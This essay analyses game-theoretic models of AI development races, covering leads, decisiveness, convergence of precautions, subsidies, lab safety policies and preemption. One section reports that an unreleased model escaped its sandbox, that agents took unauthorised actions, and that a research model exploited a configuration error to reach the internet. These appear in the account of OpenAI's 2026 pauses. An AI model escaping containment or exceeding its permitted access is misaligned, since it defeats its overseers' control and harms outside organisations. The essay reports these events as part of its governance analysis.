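
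All these figures assume that the higher score always wins, however small the advantage. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, instead uses a measure of decisiveness, *m*, which determines how much a small advantage raises the chance of winning. One such formula sets the chance at 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where *d* is the difference in score. An advantage of 0.1 then wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 60% if *m* is 4 and 73% if *m* is 10. Armstrong and colleagues' race corresponds to an infinite *m*.

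More decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most of the values Emery and colleagues try. With the formula above, two evenly matched developers with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 2/*m*. Total risk is therefore zero if *m* is 2, 50% if *m* is 4 and 80% if *m* is 10.

But a lead also adds less safety when the result is uncertain. The next table uses the same formula for the case where each developer knows its own capability and the other's.

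| | Higher score always wins | *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Level race | 100% risk | 50% risk |
| Lead of 0.3 | 70% risk | 46% risk |

At *m* = 4, the lead lets the front developer raise its safety from 50% to 62%. The follower, which still has a 40% chance of winning, cuts its safety from 50% to 42%, so the two changes nearly cancel.

The leader's character also matters in such a race. If one of two evenly matched developers has an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1, it chooses 73% safety and accepts a 40% chance of winning. Its rival feels less pressure and chooses 63% safety, so total risk falls from 50% to 33%. The result that character doesn't matter therefore depends on assuming that a tiny advantage decides the race.

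Emery and colleagues find that developers who learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut corners if they find they are close. The harm from the second effect outweighs the benefit of the first only when races are highly decisive. In moderately decisive races, developers that know only their own capabilities keep taking risks because they can't tell how they compare with their rivals, and making capabilities public is often safer.

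Emery and colleagues also let the loser's safety work affect the risk. The more that work affects the risk, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because losers tend to be weak developers that cut corners. Developers also leave safety work to one another, as countries do with cutting carbon emissions.

### When the follower gambles

A lead can also be dangerous, because the follower may deploy before it knows how to do so safely. Stafford and colleagues study this in their model of a race between two states whose technical knowledge grows randomly over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy a stronger and riskier one.

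If enmity is moderate or the follower is far behind, the follower uses a risky version only if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. If enmity is high and the follower is only somewhat behind, it uses a risky version while still behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this follower to a runner who can still win only by cutting a corner.

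For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that an early version has a 50% chance of causing disaster and that waiting removes this danger. The follower has an enmity of 0.8, so it values a rival's safe win at 0.2.

| Follower's position | Chance of winning if it waits | Value of waiting | Value of deploying early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Somewhat behind | 20% | 0.36 | 0.50 |
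| Far behind | 2% | 0.22 | 0.14 |

In the top two rows, the early version wins if it works. In the bottom row, it is so weak that it wins only one time in ten even if it causes no disaster. With an enmity of 0.4, the follower would wait in all three positions.

A careful developer that pulls slightly ahead of a hostile rival may therefore make that rival more dangerous than it was in a level race. The leader may then also deploy early to stop the rival from gambling, in which case its lead gives it no time for safety work.

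Sharing safety methods with the follower does not always solve this. Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology safer can lead a state to deploy a more dangerous version than it otherwise would. Safety improvements reliably lower total risk only once the technology is already safe enough, and that threshold is lower when enmity is high.

### Races played by people and by language models

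Two experiments published in 2026 tested how players respond to being ahead or behind. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play rival companies. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were tied. A winner or tied winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending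 on the group.

The data supported neither of the hypotheses Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitude to risk, measured before the game, did not predict their choices.

The results about position in the race come from later, exploratory analysis. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had just done so. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered those odds by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them by about a third.

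However, the evidence that position affects choices is weak. The effect is statistically significant when the analysis accounts for each player's first choice (p = 0.048) but not otherwise (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the relationship reverses, and players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, which is expected because Unsafe moves are the only way to get ahead.

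The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to take risks. A losing player never suffered a setback, so someone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment without risk. That reason would not exist in an AI race towards a shared catastrophe, because a follower that caused the catastrophe would harm itself too.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. They compared 420 model records with 340 human ones, each covering one player's choices in a game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

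Pham and colleagues also tested two of the models in games with three to five players. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices by position. "Risk-seeking" means the prompt described the company's executive as highly willing to take risks.

| Model and prompt | In front | In last place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 19.7% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking | 63.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 83.6% | 86.5% |

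Only the top row clearly resembles the human pattern. Pham and colleagues suggest that the middle row may be reversed because players that often choose Unsafe move ahead faster and so are more likely to be in the lead.

The prompt had a larger effect than position. Across the models that Pham and colleagues tested with the full range of descriptions, changing the executive described in the prompt from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. But because such a description is an instruction, this result cannot show how a company's culture holds up under competition.

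It's also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The human data are better evidence about the effect of position, but they only modestly support the claim that leaders become more careful.

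### The problem of spending a lead

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead is an advantage in capability that a team converts directly into safety. In practice, safety work takes time, and a lead gives a developer only the time until its rival catches up.

Suppose a rival will finish in year five with a coefficient of 0.60, and safety research progresses at σ = 0.10 a year. Total risk is 36%. Another developer with the same coefficient speeds up and has a system ready in year four. If it deploys at once, total risk is 40%. If it waits until year five, total risk is 36%. Waiting changes who wins compared with the race without this developer, but safety researchers still get the same five years.

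A careful developer with a coefficient of 0.30 would reduce total risk to 20% by deploying in year four, or to 18% by waiting another year. Nearly all the benefit comes from replacing the developer that would otherwise have won, and the extra year lowers risk by only two more percentage points.

The sprint that created the lead can also shorten the race. If the sprint made the rival finish six months sooner, the equally dangerous developer could wait only six months, and total risk would be 38%, higher than if it had never sprinted.

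This example assumes that the leader knows when its rival will finish. Suppose instead that the careful developer has a system ready with a coefficient of 0.30, while rivals with a coefficient of 0.60 have a combined finishing rate of 0.20 a year. If it waits a year, there is an 18% chance that one of them finishes first. Waiting a little longer lowers total risk only if

σ × a > v × (ā − a),

where *a* is the leader's coefficient, ā the rivals' and *v* the rivals' combined rate. The left side is the danger that safety research removes from the leader's system each year, and the right side is the danger that a riskier rival wins first. With these numbers, 0.03 is less than 0.06, so the leader should deploy at once.

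Rearranging the condition shows that waiting lowers total risk only if the developer's coefficient is above 0.40, which is the total risk in the race without this developer. Entry lowers total risk only if the coefficient is below 0.40. So if rivals' finishing dates are unpredictable and everyone's system becomes safer at the same rate, a developer careful enough to justify its entry would raise total risk by waiting.

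The usual reply is that a month of safety work achieves more when researchers have the frontier system, because they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. If so, the leader's system becomes safer at a faster rate than its rivals' systems do. In the example, waiting helps only if this faster rate exceeds 0.20 a year, twice the ordinary rate. At three times the ordinary rate, the leader should wait about 13 months, but this lowers total risk only from 30% to 28.6%, because the rivals may still finish first.

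Moving staff and chips into safety work could about double the speed of safety learning. In Gan's model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of the lab's compute. A lab that stopped capability research and moved that compute to safety would raise its safety share from 5% to 55% and learn about 2.2 times as fast. But Gan assumed these relationships. His equations allow safety research to become more productive as models improve, but his calibration holds its productivity constant, so his results do not test the reply.

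A dangerous system that stays in use during a pause still poses a risk, and in Gan's calibration that risk grows steeply towards the end of the takeoff period.

Gan does not report when a one-month pause stops reducing total danger, but a calculation from his parameters puts this break-even point at about month 16 of the 18-month takeoff. After that, the pause adds more danger through exposure than it removes from the future, even though about two thirds of the total danger still lies ahead at month 16. Doubling the rate of learning during the pause moves the break-even point by less than a month.

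Having a frontier system to study probably helps most late in the takeoff, when waiting is most dangerous. A leader would do better to spend much of its lead earlier, on systems that are capable enough for researchers to learn from but not yet able to cause a catastrophe. This would leave less of its lead for the most dangerous systems.

### How long leads last

Public measurements suggest that leads at the frontier are now short. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one index of language-model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest stay since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

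Other gaps are longer. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI puts the range at four to 14 months.

At Gan's assumed learning rate of 0.086 a month, seven weeks of safety work cuts the remaining hazard by about 13%. The table applies his rate to these gaps. It assumes that the wait comes at the start of the takeoff and that total risk would be 75% without the wait. It leaves out the added exposure from waiting, which is small at that stage.

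| Length of wait | Cut in remaining hazard | Total risk if all three labs wait | Total risk if only the leader waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 13% | 70% | 73% |
| Three months | 23% | 66% | 72% |
| Four months | 29% | 63% | 71% |
| Seven months | 45% | 53% | 69% |
| Twelve months | 64% | 39% | 66% |

The right-hand column assumes that each lab's frontier system accounts for a third of the danger and that the other two labs don't react. A leader that spends a typical lead on safety work then lowers total risk by less than two percentage points. Even a lead as long as GPT-4's would lower it by only nine points. With σ at 0.10 a year, as in the earlier examples, seven weeks of safety work would remove little more than 1% of the remaining danger.

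The seven-week median measures how long a model stays in first place, but a decision to wait depends on the developer's lead. The median may understate how long a company stays ahead, because a model's time in first place ends even when the same company replaces it with a better one. A high score on an index of test results also does not show how close a developer is to finishing the race.

A distant rival may limit the leader's safety more than the nearest one does. Suppose a friendly rival is two months behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a hostile one is seven months behind with an enmity of 1. The ratios of lead to enmity are 10 and 7, so by the formula for several followers, the hostile rival limits the leader's safety. For a leader that worries mainly about one distant competitor, the seven-month gap may matter more than the seven-week median, but the leader can use those months only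 if the rivals in between would also hold back.

A company's lead may also be larger than its public releases suggest. Anthropic kept its first Claude model unreleased for most of a year, and a public ranking during that time would not have included it. A follower can hide its progress in the same way, so a leader that sees a six-month lead in released models may have much less time than it thinks.

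## Whether a careful developer stays careful in competition

In the worked example, the careful entrant's risk coefficient stays at 0.30 from when it joins the race until somebody finishes. But a developer may join years before the finish, and total risk depends on how careful it is at the end. If competition raises the entrant's coefficient to 0.40, entry no longer lowers total risk, and above 0.40 entry increases it.

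Developers can also become alike because the careless ones improve. If they all end up at 0.45, total risk is 33.8%, lower than when the entrant stays at 0.30 and its rivals at 0.60. The winner-identity effect disappears whenever developers converge, but total risk can rise or fall.

### Why everyone may take the same precautions

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives an argument for complete convergence. Each player chooses *x*, how loosely to restrict a risky technology. If *x* exceeds an unknown threshold, the technology causes a catastrophe for everybody. F(*x*) is the probability that *x* exceeds the threshold.

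A looser technology is also stronger. Player *i* wins with probability x_i^α / (sum of x_j^α), where x_i is how loose its technology is and α is how decisive the contest is. If α is close to 0, all players have about the same chance whatever they do. If α is very large, the loosest player almost certainly wins. Each player values a catastrophe at −1, a rival's safe win at 0, and its own safe win at π. Careful players have a lower π. A player with a π of 0.1 would accept at most one extra percentage point of catastrophe risk for ten extra points of winning probability.

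The proof relies on the fact that only the loosest player's choice determines the risk of catastrophe. Suppose another player is stricter. If it loosens its restrictions a little, the loosest choice stays the same, so the danger doesn't change, but its own chance of winning goes up. It keeps gaining in this way until it is as loose as the loosest player. So players can't be in equilibrium while their restrictions differ, however differently they value safety. (This covers pure strategies, in which players do not choose at random.)

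Now suppose all players have the same restrictions. A player that tightens its own loses some chance of winning without reducing the danger, because the others are as loose as before. A player that loosens its own gains some chance of winning but makes a catastrophe more likely. The most reckless player, the one with the highest π, is the most tempted to loosen. If that player prefers to keep the common level, so does everyone else, which means that player determines which common levels can last.

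Polborn works through a case where the risk rises in proportion to looseness. With *N* players, the odds of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium are

[(N − 1) / N²] × [απ / (1 + π/N)],

where π belongs to the most reckless player. For two players, this gives the following risks.

| Values of π | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 6.9% |
| 0.01 and 0.1 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 41.7% |
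| 0.1 and 0.1 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 41.7% |

Replacing one of two careless developers with a careful one makes no difference, although this comparison is usually the most favourable to a safety-motivated entrant.

When the contest is less decisive, loosening restrictions gains a player less, so the risk falls for everyone. But the careful player still ends up with the same restrictions as its rival. If the contest is decisive enough (a large enough α), players drop all restrictions, even when each values victory far less than it fears catastrophe.

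These are also the best cases. Every player having no restrictions is always an equilibrium, since no player can reduce the danger by being the only one to add restrictions. Two careful developers could therefore end up with no restrictions if each expected the other to have none.

### What the convergence result assumes

The result depends mostly on the shared threshold, which makes it harmless for the careful developer to catch up. In a variation not in Polborn's paper, each system has its own independent chance of causing a catastrophe. With α = 1 and π values of 0.01 and 0.1, the careful developer then accepts a risk of 0.09% and the careless one 0.8%. With a shared threshold, both accept 2.3%. The careful developer stays careful when the risks are independent, but it wins only about one time in ten.

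A developer can also stay careful if only the winner's system is dangerous. In the moderately decisive race described earlier, the less hostile developer stayed safer than its rival.

Polborn also assumes that loosening restrictions costs nothing, but he discusses a version in which *x* is an expensive investment in the technology. Players that value victory about equally still choose exactly the same level, but one that values it much less than its rival may stop at a safer level because catching up isn't worth the money.

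A developer that places no value on winning has no reason to loosen its restrictions either. Polborn gives the example of Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. When Compton first heard in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the ocean or the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take the chance. He later agreed to proceed if the calculated probability was below about three in a million. Founders who join a race to make sure a careful developer wins do value winning, so they have a reason to loosen their restrictions.

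### Splitting a budget between performance and safety

A developer that wants to stay careful also has to spend money on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The odds that its system is safe rise with the compute it uses for safety, but they may fall as performance rises, since more capable systems can be harder to make safe. The parameter θ measures the size of this effect, so that a 1% increase in performance lowers the odds of safety by about θ%.

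Suppose that performance and safety both grow with the square root of the compute used for them, and that θ is 1. A rich developer puts 50 units of compute into each, and its system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A second developer has the same methods but only 60 units. If it puts 50 units into performance to match its rival, it has 10 left for safety and its risk rises to 36%. If it puts 30 into each, its risk stays at 20%, but its chance of winning drops from 50% to 44%.

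In this example, staying safe puts the poorer developer at a small performance disadvantage, which lowers its chance of winning by only a few percentage points. In a more decisive contest, the same disadvantage would lower that chance much more.

The value of θ also determines how cheaper compute affects safety. If a developer quadruples its spending on both safety and performance, its performance doubles. Its risk falls from 20% to 15% if θ is 0.5, but rises to 26% if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if θ is above a critical value, which is 1 in this example. A developer short of money may therefore build a weaker system that is either safer or more dangerous, depending on θ.

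Their equations also allow one developer to fear disaster more than another. With the same square roots, θ = 1, and each system carrying its own risk, there is a solution in which the careless developer's loss from a disaster equals the value of a win, and the careful developer's loss is twice that.

| Compute price for the careful developer | Its risk | Rival's risk | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
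| Same as its rival's | 6.7% | 8.6% | 46% |
| Four times its rival's | 6.3% | 7.5% | 31% |

The careful developer stays safer than its rival in both rows. Paying more for compute makes it less likely to win, but no less careful. The example uses a single set of assumed values, but it shows that the complete convergence in Polborn's model is not a general feature of races.

Jensen and colleagues find that an investor who gives a careful developer cheap compute can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how careful the developer is and what makes it careful. They first define a careful developer as one that thinks safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to subsidise the careful developer than the rival. If the two developers' views differ only somewhat, subsidising the careful one often makes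 the race more dangerous.

If "careful" instead means that a developer would lose more in a disaster, subsidising its rival is often better than subsidising the careful developer. The careful developer won't compromise much on safety anyway, so extra money changes its precautions less than it would change its rival's.

A very large subsidy to either developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wishes, because the other developer can no longer compete and the subsidised one can spend freely on safety. This assumes that performance is valuable only for winning. A company that also earns more from a stronger system would still have a reason to improve performance.

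Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, but did not prove them. Developers in the model cannot enter or leave the race, so the results apply to funding a careful developer that is already in it.

### When unsafe developers take over

Neither of these models includes the possibility that careful developers disappear because less careful ones do better. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever earns more. The copying could represent companies changing their practices or investors moving their money to more successful companies.

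Players in a population of 100 race in pairs, and each follows one of three strategies. Some always take precautions, some never do, and conditional players take them in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move. Precautions slightly reduce a player's payoff in each round. A player that skips them moves *s* times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its own gains. The probability of disaster is *p* for a player that skips precautions in every round.

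If the prize is near, the small gains and costs of each round hardly matter. The table shows average payoffs per round when *s* is 1.5 and *p* is 50%, in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe player needs to finish.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones. But if half the population is safe and half unsafe, safe players earn 0.25 on average and unsafe players 0.56, so the unsafe strategy spreads. Han and colleagues show that safe play spreads only if

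p > 1 − 1/(3s),

whereas a population of safe players earns more than a population of unsafe ones as soon as *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. With *s* at 1.5, these limits are 78% and 33%. Between them, players abandon precautions that would have left them all better off. In a simulation with *p* at 75%, unsafe players made up 81% of the population on average. With *p* at 90%, they almost vanished.

Conditional players do no better than the others when the prize is near, because they are already one round behind when they respond to an unsafe rival, and the rival wins. If the prize is very distant, the gains from each round matter more than the prize, and one bad round does little harm. Conditional players then help to keep precautions common. In simulations with a race of a million rounds and *p* at 75%, unsafe players made up between 13% and 20% of the population, depending on how often others detected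 them.

If real races work like this, a developer may be careful for years and then stop being careful near the finish, which is when its coefficient matters for total risk. A good early safety record is then weak evidence of how it will act at the end. Han and colleagues add that announcements of the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence could lead developers to cut precautions. They also find that unsafe play takes over in more cases when more than two teams race, because the chance that at least one of them is unsafe increases.

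In these models, a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk. The finding that unsafe play is better for everyone when *p* is below 33% therefore leaves out harm to rivals and the public, so it does not show how much risk the world should accept.

### Unequal connections

In Han and colleagues' simulations, any player can meet any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, leave out the conditional strategy and put players on networks, where they race against and copy only their neighbours. The results hardly change if every player has the same number of neighbours, but unsafe play becomes less common in almost all the cases they tried if a few hubs have many neighbours and most players have few.

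The payoffs in the last table suggest a reason. An unsafe hub earns 0.75 from each safe neighbour, but its success leads neighbours to copy it, and it then earns only 0.375 from each. A safe hub whose neighbours copy it keeps earning 0.50 from each.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made the best-connected players always choose safety. When the prize was near and safety was better for everyone, a small share of such players moved much of the population towards safety. Giving them extra money or speed did not make up for having too few of them. When the prize was far off, one such player at the largest hub was usually enough to make the whole population of 1,000 safe.

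A race between a few frontier developers looks more like the case where everyone competes with everyone, so a careful company may not be able to become a hub of this kind. The advantage of hubs also depends on earning more from their extra connections. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's earnings by its number of neighbours, most of the effect disappeared.

### Anthropic's pause policy

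From September 2023, Anthropic had a public policy not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer contains a general commitment to pause. The company is keeping its existing safeguards regardless of what its rivals do, including those meant to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, but it turned many of the stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

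Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until it matches their precautions.

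In a close race with at least one careless rival, neither commitment applies. The leader on a public index of model capability changes about every seven weeks, so a developer will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor is close.

Anthropic explains that total risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the company that paused could no longer contribute safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its reasoning is similar to Polborn's, in which the most reckless player determines everyone's precautions.

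When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action. It added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone. As an example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

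Anthropic's behaviour may change less than the wording of its policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy already had an escape clause, which by the policy's second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a danger threshold without equivalent ones. They had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. In their view, the burdensome requirements gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, and being open about the constraint was better than leaving in place a promise it would not honour.

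But Williams and Freund also write that Anthropic has changed its starting point. It used to begin with strong future safeguards and could lower them if other developers did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will raise them if others do so or if it has a clear lead. If two developers both had such a rule, each could wait indefinitely for the other to raise its safeguards first. Careful players get stuck in a bad equilibrium this way in Polborn's model.

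This is evidence that competition has weakened a careful developer's promises, though not yet its existing safeguards. Rivals also moved towards Anthropic. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now done so. The frameworks do not show how dangerous a company's systems are, but if they have made rivals safer, they have lowered total risk and narrowed the gap between Anthropic and everyone else. Williams and Freund worry that the other companies may now use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

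### Pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the following months. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said the pause in training models for deployment lasted two weeks. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

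Polborn's result that nobody gains by tightening alone does not cover new information, so a pause by one company need not contradict it. If an escape makes the whole technology look more dangerous, even the most reckless player may want tighter restrictions, and a safer common level becomes possible. Two companies pausing in the same summer fits that account, but it also fits a simpler one in which each was repairing its own systems and trying to avoid further harm to outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Even a company with no special concern about catastrophe would want to stop such activity.

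The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. The company fixed these flaws before it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

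OpenAI based its return on the state of its own systems and did not wait to see what its rivals did, which is some evidence that competition does not remove all caution. But the pause lasted only 11 days, less than a quarter of the seven weeks that a model typically spends in first place, so OpenAI probably lost little of its position.

A company can sacrifice more by cancelling a release, because it loses sales and attention. In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests. That decision goes against the rush to release that Choi and colleagues describe, though OpenAI already had an earlier Astra model on the market. Like Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model in 2022, it kept a system from the public without stopping research on the next one.

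In all these cases, a company stopped for days or weeks because of problems with its own models. The cases do not show whether a company would hold back for months while a less careful rival overtook it, which is the situation Anthropic rewrote its policy to address. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even when its policy does not require a pause.

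## How distrust of rivals makes a careful developer hurry

In Polborn's model, players loosen their precautions because they want to win. A developer that does not care who wins can still have reason to hurry if it thinks a rival's system would be more dangerous than its own. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) includes this kind of distrust in a preemption game, in which each player tries to act just before the other. Tan revised the game in May 2026.

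### Why the cost of catastrophe cancels

Tan's players are two states, but the same algebra fits two companies. Each has a system that it could deploy now, and it has to decide whether to go first. Deployment costs *I*, and π is the probability that the system is safe. A safe system is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S* and the leader keeps the rest. An unsafe system costs both players *D*, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are

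leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player prefers to lead if the first payoff is larger. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it drops out when one is subtracted from the other. The player therefore deploys if

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

Tan assumes the winner takes nearly everything, so *S* is close to 0 and the threshold is about *I*/π. If *I* is 10 and π is 0.60, the threshold is about 16.7, whether *D* is 100 or a million.

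A developer with no rival would deploy only if it expected to gain. When *S* is 0, this means *V* must be above [I + (1 − π)D]/π, which is 83.3 when *D* is 100. Between 16.7 and 83.3, competing developers deploy even though they expect to lose, and Tan calls this range the suicide region. At a *V* of 50, for example, leading is worth −20 and following is worth −40. If *D* doubles to 200, the payoffs drop to −60 and −80, and leading is still better by 20 points.

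The region widens as *D* grows, from 66.7 when *D* is 100 to 133.3 when it is 200. Tan's discussion gets this right, but his third proposition has the sign reversed. It measures the width as the lower threshold minus the upper one, which is a negative number that falls as *D* rises, and then states that it increases. His second proposition, on when the region exists, contains a different mistake. Its condition depends on *V*, which appears in neither threshold. Comparing the two thresholds gives

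D > SI / [(1 − 2S)(1 − π)].

When *S* is 0, any positive *D* is enough. If the follower gets a fifth of the value, *D* has to be above 8.3. Neither mistake affects the cancellation.

Tan contrasts his result with nuclear deterrence. A country that holds back from a first strike keeps the peace, so the harm a nuclear war would do makes attacking less attractive. In his AI game, a developer that holds back prevents nothing, because its rival deploys instead.

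### The saviour premium

Suppose now that a developer thinks its own system is safe with probability π_self and its rival's with a lower probability, π_rival. With *S* at 0, it expects catastrophe to cost it (1 − π_self)D if it leads and (1 − π_rival)D if it follows. These no longer cancel, and leading is better than following by

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the extra value that the developer puts on going first because it expects its rival's system to be more dangerous. The premium lowers the deployment threshold to

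[I − D(π_self − π_rival)] / π_self.

The table keeps *I* at 10 and π_self at 0.60.

| Cost of catastrophe, *D* | Rival equally safe | Rival 5 points less safe | Rival 10 points less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 200 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0 means the developer would deploy even a worthless system to stop its rival from going first. If it trusts its rival as much as itself, its fear of catastrophe doesn't affect when it deploys. If it distrusts its rival, a greater fear of catastrophe (a larger *D*) makes it deploy sooner.

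The developer may deploy without thinking that deployment is a good idea. With *D* at 100, a rival 5 points less safe and a *V* of 10, leading is worth −44 and following −45, so it deploys to make its expected loss slightly smaller.

The premium can also be negative. If the developer thinks its rival is 5 points safer, the threshold rises to 25 when *D* is 100 and to 33.3 when *D* is 200. Fear of catastrophe then makes the developer more patient. So whether a worried founder hurries depends on how safe the founder thinks rivals are. Tan's examples include Musk, who presented his company xAI as a correction to flaws he saw in OpenAI's and Google's systems.

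Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that people survive, would not slow the race and might speed it up. If the disaster raised a developer's estimate of *D* from 100 to 200, the threshold for a 5-point gap would fall from 8.3 to 0. But this assumes that the disaster doesn't change the developer's opinion of its own methods. If the developer also learned that its system was only 50% likely to be safe, and only 2 points safer than its rival's, the threshold would rise to 12.

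Distrust also weakens one of Tan's remedies, sharing the prize. If the follower got half the value, two equally safe developers would have no reason to go first, however large *V* was. A developer that thought its rival 10 points less safe would still go first, because with *D* at 100 the premium alone covers the cost of deployment.

Tan's other remedy is a deposit that the leader forfeits if it deploys an unsafe system. The follower doesn't pay it, so it doesn't cancel out when a developer compares leading with following. If the leader has a 40% chance of losing the deposit, a deposit of 12.5 adds 5 to the expected cost of leading, which exactly offsets the premium for a 5-point gap. People may not respond to private costs this way, however. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, raising an already high private risk did not make players more careful.

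### How early is too early

The saviour premium holds π_self fixed, but in Tan's learning formula, π = 1 − exp(−λτ), it depends on the research time, τ. If λ is 0.2 a year, the developer's system is safe with probability 63% after five years of research and 55% after four.

Suppose the rival will deploy a system in year five with a 42% risk of catastrophe, 5 points higher than the risk from the careful developer's system that year. If the careful developer deploys in year four to get in first, the risk is 45%. Hurrying adds 8 points of risk to its own system, so the risk is 3 points higher than if it had let the rival win.

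A smaller head start would have lowered the risk. Deploying one month before the rival lowers the safety of the developer's system by about 0.6 points, so it keeps most of its 5-point advantage. The two systems are equally safe if the developer deploys about seven and a half months early, and with any longer head start the developer's system is less safe than the rival's. With a 10-point advantage, the two are equally safe at about 14 months.

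If the two developers learn at different rates, going first lowers the risk only if

λ_self × τ_self > λ_rival × τ_rival.

The 5-point gap corresponds to learning about 15% faster than the rival, which lets the developer spend about 13% less time on research. A developer that doesn't know its rival's schedule to within a few months may therefore hurry too much, even if it is right that its methods are better.

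### Whether the rival was about to deploy

Tan's calculation assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys at the same moment, so waiting never prevents a deployment. In a real race, both developers might hold back for another year.

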